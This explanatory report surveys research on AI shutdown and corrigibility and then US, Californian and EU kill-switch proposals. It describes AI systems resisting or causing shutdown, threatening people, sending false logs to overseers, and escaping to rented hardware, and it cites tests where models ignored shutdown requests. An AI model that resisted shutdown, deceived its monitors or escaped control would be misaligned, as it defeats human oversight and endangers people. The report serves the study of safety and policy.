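Suppose plans of a certain kind are good 60% of the time, but a design error makes the robot 99% sure of them. The person makes mistakes 5% of the time, above the robot's 2% limit, so the robot goes ahead without asking. The average result is −2, whereas waiting would have averaged $6-14\times0.05=5.3$. The same error that made the off switch necessary also led the robot to bypass it. The paper recommends a separate shutdown module, small enough for engineers to verify, that would ideally work even if the rest of the design were badly wrong.

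Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. A robot with other sources, such as her private messages, might disable the switch, read the messages and then decide for itself.

Being unsure how to achieve its goal doesn't necessarily make an AI accept correction either. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would want to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

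### What to pay an AI for shutting down

Soares and colleagues set a high standard for a corrigible AI. It should tolerate correction, not deceive its programmers, repair a broken off switch or at least report it, and build only AIs that are also corrigible. They then examined a small part of the problem, an AI with a shutdown button. This AI should shut down when the button is pressed, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise do its job.

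The obvious method is to reward the AI for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the right reward is hard to find. Suppose finishing its job is worth 10 points to the AI, and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button first. By giving up 1 point, the AI can make a press either impossible or certain. If the reward for shutting down is $c$, leaving the button alone is worth $5+c/2$ on average. Blocking the button is worth 9, which is better if $c$ is below 8. Causing a press is worth $c-1$, which is better if $c$ is above 12. The AI therefore leaves the button alone only when the reward is between 8 and 12.

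If interfering loses the AI only 0.1, as might be the case for a more capable AI, the safe range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. The right reward also changes over time. If the job turns out to be worth 20, a reward of 10 is much too low, and the AI has a reason to block the button.

An AI that seeks shutdown might do something terrible to make people switch it off if it can't reach its own off button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson say they think this problem is manageable. They recommend building such an AI on purpose, because if it ever worked out how to escape human control, it would use that ability to switch itself off. But an AI with access to its own button would press it at once and do no work. Designers would have to keep the button out of reach, which would again give the AI a reason to threaten people into pressing it.

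Stuart Armstrong proposed a more precise fix, called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward for shutting down to match what the AI expects from carrying on. If carrying on becomes worth 20, so does shutting down. The AI then won't give up any reward to stop someone pressing the off button, but Soares and colleagues found two faults in this approach.

The AI has no reason to make its creations respond to the shutdown button, because its reward for shutting down adjusts to cancel any loss. If it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it won't spend even a minute making sure that the machinery stops when people switch the AI off.

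The AI also has a reason to press the button when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the AI expects 10 if the button isn't pressed. The rule gives it the same amount if the button is pressed, so it gets 10 either way, twice what it expects from watching. An AI that couldn't build an arm might instead commit itself to causing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would switch it off.

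Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements, even in a simple model where they could write down what the AI valued. A language model has no line of code that sets how much it values shutdown. During training, developers can reward it for stopping, but they can't directly see what it learns from the reward.

### Learning from interruptions

A machine could learn to avoid interruptions without understanding them. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting one indoors. People carry it back inside whenever it rains, so half its trips get no reward and the average is 5 per trip. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though people wanted it to fetch boxes in dry weather.

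In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a learning system as safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Some common methods already do this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives the example of Q-learning, which values a step by the best action that could follow it. A Q-learning robot still values going outside at 10, because fetching the box remains the best thing to do there. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, including any that people forced on the robot, so it values going outside at 5.

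The guarantee holds only if the robot keeps trying different actions and people don't interrupt it all the time, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. It also applies only to what a robot learns from experience, so it offers little protection against an AI that already understands the off switch and plans around it.

This approach is nearly the opposite of the off-switch game, in which the robot treats an interruption as evidence that its plan was bad. Which is better depends on why people interrupt. The robot should learn from being stopped when it is about to run someone over, but not from being stopped because of rain, which has nothing to do with how well it fetches boxes.

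This work applies poorly to language models. Developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model directly towards behaviour that earned more reward, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes these methods with Sarsa as not safely interruptible without changes. A developer could leave interrupted runs out of the training data, but that would exclude the runs that people had the best reasons to stop. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes making an interrupted robot believe it is still working and earning rewards. That might work for a simple robot, but a capable model might detect the deception, and its training data will have included text about off switches long before anyone interrupts it.

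### No preference between long and short lives

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers what it expects from being shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops his remedy, which is to train agents that have neither preference. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Such an agent would rather collect two coins than one in a ten-step trajectory, but has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step one.

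Having no preference between two things differs from liking them equally. Someone who liked two jobs equally would take whichever paid £1 more, but someone torn between becoming a lawyer and a musician might not be swayed even by £1,000. Similarly, a POST agent wouldn't give anything up to extend its life, even if a longer one would bring many more coins. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, it would prepare sensibly for each possible length of life while ignoring how likely each one is.

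Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that Thornley's theorem shows a need for this remedy. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something revolting it has found but drops it when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down. An urgent request would also give it reason to suspect that something might be badly wrong. The theorem does not cover an agent that inherently dislikes tampering with its shutdown button, but Thorstad thinks an AI that cared about people's wishes would have this dislike.

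This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but people would most need the off switch if they had failed to make the AI care about their wishes. Thorstad replies that an AI could fall well short of perfect obedience and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after they had begged it to stop. Neither side has a good way to measure how indifferent a badly trained AI would be.

Researchers have begun to test the remedy with a training method called DReST, which reduces an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown. The agent should learn to vary that length at random and still do its task well at each length. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that simple agents moving around small grids learned to do both. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended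 the tests to more complex agents and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also tested the language models in a situation unlike their training, where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. This is encouraging, but an agent with ten independent opportunities and a 30% chance of interfering each time would still interfere at least once in 97% of cases. Both models are also far smaller than the ones companies use as agents.

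Thorstad also objects that such agents do less useful work. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or delay shutdown and collect 100. An ordinary agent always delays. A DReST agent delays half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets full marks for usefulness because the tests compare it only with the best possible result for the run length it chose. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. One could reply that an agent shouldn't extend its own life, and that people who want 100 coins can let it run longer. But a delivery robot that doesn't care how long it runs has no reason to recharge its battery, so someone would have to plug it in or train it separately to recharge.

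### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives an AI five separate goals in order of priority. It should wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid effects that it can't reverse and, last, do its task. The goals are weighted so unequally that success at the task can never make up for breaking a safety rule. Suppose the AI scores 55 for waiting for approval and −55 for acting without it, a difference of 110. If the other four goals together can never make a difference of more than 108, the AI always scores higher by waiting.

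The AI values waiting for its own sake, so it waits even for someone who often makes mistakes. This solves the main problem in the off-switch game, but the proof requires a cap on how much the task can be worth. The design also makes the AI seek approval for every action. An agent that takes 10,000 steps and waits ten seconds for each approval would spend about 28 hours waiting, and few people would still be reading the requests carefully by the end.

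Nayebi extends the proof to many steps, to AIs that the first one creates and to goals that it has learned imperfectly. The inequalities this requires can all hold only if the AI values a reward one step ahead at less than a tenth of the same reward now, which would make it too short-sighted for most long tasks. The upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than tenfold with each step. After ten steps, any error in learning or planning is multiplied by over a billion, so the limit guarantees almost nothing unless the AI learns and plans almost perfectly.

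Nayebi suggests ways to apply the five goals to current language models, such as measuring how likely a model is to stop when told and checking its statements against reliable sources. Developers could try this, but the proof applies to an AI that pursues the five goals in order of priority, and training a model on five ranked scores doesn't guarantee that it will do so.

### Language models and requests to stop

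Apart from the work on interruptions, these results are about agents that have settled preferences or goals and choose whatever best serves those goals or preferences. Present language models fit this description only loosely. In Palisade's tests, for example, their obedience depended partly on where the instruction to allow shutdown appeared. A model may also write that it is unsure whether its plan is good and then carry it out anyway, so its stated doubts don't prove that it has the kind of uncertainty that makes the robot wait. Training on longer tasks may make models more like the agents in the theory.

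Most of the theories also assume the agent knows that a person with authority is pressing the button, but a language model often sees only text that could have come from anyone. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven recent models disobeyed an average of 0.8% to 3.6% of genuine, verifiable shutdown requests, depending on the set of tasks. They also hid fake requests in files that the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none, but it also ignored nearly half of the real requests on the same set of tasks when it had no way to check who was asking.

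An AI that obeys every shutdown request is easy to sabotage, but it becomes hard to switch off if it treats every request as suspect. Biyani and colleagues gave AI models a tool for checking a request's digital signature, and most of the models then obeyed real requests much more often. The tool can't help when a model confirms that a request is real but keeps working anyway, as some did to finish their tasks.

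## Kill switches in law and in practice

If an AI doesn't stop when told to, people can still cut off its accounts, computers or electricity. How well this works depends on who controls those things and how quickly they act. American lawmakers spent much of 2026 arguing about who should be able to order a shutdown.

### What there is to switch off

A large AI system has no single off switch. Companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many of them, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. One copy of a model may be doing something dangerous while thousands of others answer customers' questions. A "kill switch" can therefore mean anything from ending one agent's session to stopping every copy of a model or cutting the power to a building.

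Existing products mostly work on a small scale. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account. It then blocks the passwords, digital keys and other credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but presumably the product can block only the credentials it knows about.

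Somebody also has to notice the problem before a kill switch can help. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's figures, from a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, are less comforting. Its monitors had ten chances to catch each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. They caught eight of the attacks all ten times and missed 20 all ten times. If each attempt had an even chance of catching an attack, only one attack in 1,024 would have escaped all ten. The monitors must be unable to detect certain kinds of attack, so running them again would help little.

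### Six steps that end in a power cut

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine how American authorities could stop an AI that had escaped control. They list the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
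|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the AI | Its developer or the firm using it | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or doesn't respond, and a court order takes time |
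| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Many companies have to act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut off grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI has computers abroad |

If six separate steps could each stop an AI, and each had a 50% chance of failing independently of the others, all six would fail in only 1.6% of cases. But Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI could cause several failures at once by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false monitoring data. If false data alone had a 50% chance of convincing everyone that nothing was wrong, then half the time nobody would try the other five steps.

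In Colgan and colleagues' main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented hardware. Over several weeks the agent, which is not a superintelligence, breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends its owner false logs. The model's developer can't switch the agent off because the licence gave the developer no control over it. Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a medium-sized emergency because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a larger one.

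They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies involved wouldn't act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and a power cut would be a weak fallback at best. Officials would first have to find the hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more sites could do it, including small ones that attract little attention.

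Backup power is another obstacle. It kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. If a site had enough diesel for 48 hours, a one-terabyte model could be copied out at 100 megabytes a second in less than three hours, so cutting the grid power would achieve little unless someone also cut the network.

Some data centres may not depend on grid power, so cutting it would not stop them. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, would rely mainly on power generated on site, though some may never be built. When the gas turbines at one small off-grid centre in Virginia went down for 24 hours, the site ran on diesel generators. To stop such a site from outside, officials would also have to interrupt its fuel supply.

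An even more drastic option is to disconnect whole regions from the internet, which Michael Vermeer examined as a response to an AI that had already spread around the world. He found that this could slow the AI but would severely disrupt essential services, and it probably wouldn't work completely because the internet has so many alternative routes. He also considered releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one, but these are speculative and people might lose control of them too.

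### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, is the most detailed federal proposal. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July. It would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others and meets two tests:

- Developing the system took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
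- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Companies that meet both tests would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. These include an AI interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million of damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

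After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also take the case to a federal appeals court.

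Breaking the rules could bring a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is about 15 times what a company that barely met the revenue test would earn from its system in a day, but it would deter a market leader much less. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025 came to $55 million a day, so it could have kept a model running and paid the fine with a little over a third of its revenue. A court order, which the Act would let the Attorney General seek, would probably be the stronger threat.

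The Act would do little in Colgan and colleagues' example. The mid-sized firm running the agent would probably not meet the revenue test. The developer might meet it but has no means of stopping the agent. More broadly, Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

### Whether the Act would have covered the Hugging Face breach

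Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two reasons why the Act might not have applied to it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in one of OpenAI's own tests. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The Act also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI hadn't released. An unreleased model has no customers, so it would also fail the revenue test.

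The testing exemption is open to argument. The Act defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and the agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the Act doesn't define "other structured testing", a phrase that fits OpenAI's evaluation quite well. The requirement that the system be on offer is harder to get around.

The bill's timing may explain the mismatch. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters probably wrote these definitions without knowing about the breach.

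The exemption for testing is reasonable because, without it, every experiment that provoked a model into resisting shutdown, such as Palisade's, could count as an incident. Congress could keep the exemption but end it as soon as an AI affects a computer outside the test. It could also apply the rules to unreleased models, which companies may use heavily for their own research.

The 15-day reporting deadline would need to change too. OpenAI's agents set up their message board and attacked Hugging Face in less than a week, so a company that took the full 15 days would have told the government only after the incident was over.

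At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. He will have a say in the House agenda in the next session, because Democrats will control the chamber and elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favour.

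Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry and has encouraged it to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring finds interest in kill switches in both parties, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

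### Other bills and laws

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but leave the switch with the companies. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

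An article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website describes another federal proposal, which would give companies seven days to report incidents to a federal department and give the department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. This timeline is about twice as fast as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, but still slower than the breach unfolded.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He returned to the idea after the breaches of 2026. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that his executive order of 18 September gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend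 changes to the law, but did not require any company to install anything.

Their report recommends letting state officials stop a model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says the order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and, after every order, investigate what had happened.

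The kill-switch power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers of large systems to show that they can shut them down. The demonstration may matter more than the deadline, because a company that has never tried to stop every copy of its system may not know whether it can.

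None of this is binding yet. On 23 November Newsom said his staff had drafted a bill and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

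Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or help run power grids. They must be able to ignore or reverse a system's output and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the stop button to the people using a particular system. A hospital could stop its own diagnostic tool, but not the model behind it or anyone else's copy. A separate part of the Act lets the European Commission require developers of the most capable general models to restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. This power is closer to the American proposals, but it doesn't by itself stop copies already running elsewhere.

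The British government has so far refused to legislate for an AI kill switch. In a crisis, ministers could make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but the Act was not written with AI in mind.

| Law or proposal | Who decides to stop the AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
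| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Blocked from quick passage in the Senate |
| California's SB 1047 | Mainly the company | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's new recommendations | State officials, if the company doesn't act | Awaiting legislation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system in use | Law, but the duty doesn't yet apply |

### When hospitals and firms depend on the model

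Switching off a widely used model would also stop the work people do with it. When Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's size tests would exempt a small medical program, but the program would still fail if it relied on a large model that the government had shut down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same worry about businesses. In 2024 one faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

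Dependence also makes officials slower to act. Suppose switching off a model for a day costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. If people come to rely on the model so heavily that a day's shutdown costs $10 billion, the chance has to be above 10%. The more useful the model is, the more evidence officials need to justify a shutdown, and they may get that evidence too late. *Can't we just unplug it?* argues that people may also fail to notice sudden gains in ability in time, so faster ways to shut down data centres may be only "a minor palliative".

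The usual reply is that people should prepare substitutes. The AI Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities, and moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier version. Hospitals already keep generators and paper forms for power and computer failures. But an earlier version may share the fault that caused the shutdown, and a rival company may not have enough spare hardware to take on millions of new users overnight.

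### Misuse of the switch and attacks on it

A government could use a shutdown power against a company or user it disliked. The AI Kill Switch Act is vulnerable to this because it would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. An emergency order could include such a suspension, though the Secretary could give the order only after a covered incident. Chatbots often do things their developers didn't intend, so a determined official might easily find such an incident.

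Under the Act, the order has to be proportionate, Congress gets a report and the appeals court can review the decision. The checks in California's recommendations look stronger because they call for the least restrictive measure and let a developer seek quick relief in court. But a judge who misread the evidence could allow a dangerous model to be turned back on, and few judges have experience with this kind of evidence.

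The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the switch itself as the greater danger. Anyone who took over a switch that could stop a nation's AI could paralyse whatever depended on it. A hostile state or a rival AI might want to do that.

Engineers can reduce this risk by giving each of several people a key and requiring more than one of them to agree. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining any one key, and each keyholder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

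| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can use the switch | Chance that the keyholders can't |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 10% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three keys | 0.0001% | 27% |

Requiring any two of three keys is better than a single key on both counts, but requiring all three makes the switch hard to use when people need it. These figures hold only if the keys fail independently. One stolen password list or telephone outage could affect all three, and an AI resisting shutdown would have a strong reason to look for such a weakness.

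### Copies that an order can't reach

A federal order binds companies under the jurisdiction of American courts. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, describes in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* how an AI could escape such an order. It could rent hardware from a cloud company, which might not know what it was hosting, and its developer could then no longer turn it off. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work on an agent that can move to new hardware faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

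Published weights cause a similar difficulty even if no AI escapes, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider how a company makes its weights available when the Secretary updates the definitions, but it can't give the company control over other people's computers.

A partial shutdown would still help, because the largest data centres can run far more copies than a few rented machines, but it might not help for long. If an AI had 1,000 copies and people stopped 99% of them, ten would be left. If those doubled every day, there would be more than 1,000 again within a week, so people would have a few days to find the remaining copies.

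In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips run only with a valid licence. A chip would stop when its licence lapsed, so nobody would have to find it to shut it down. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attacks, and all the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to build it in. Chips already in use without the mechanism would keep working. The plan would also give whoever issued the licences enormous power, because they could shut down the chips that depended on them.

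### Companies, Washington or the states

A company usually knows its own system best and can act within minutes, but it loses money by switching off a product. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies have repeatedly found reasons to dismiss warning signs, for instance by saying that an AI planning to steal its own weights was too incompetent to succeed. OpenAI paused research runs after the Hugging Face breach, but withdrawing a product with paying customers over an ambiguous warning is harder than pausing research after a public embarrassment.

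Officials don't lose sales by ordering a shutdown, but they know less about the system than the company does and depend largely on what it tells them. They also answer to politicians. The president can fire a Secretary of Homeland Security, and a president who saw AI as essential to the stock market and to competition with China might not want anyone to order a shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when it would be justified.

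One compromise is to let the company act first and the government step in if it doesn't, as California proposes. Adding a second government as a backstop would make it less likely that everyone missed a real emergency, but it would make a mistaken shutdown more likely, because either government could order one alone.

Whether states can share the power depends partly on Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep state laws that offer more protection than the federal one. Lieu also wants to let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, but has asked the industry whether it would rather deal with the federal government or with 50 states.
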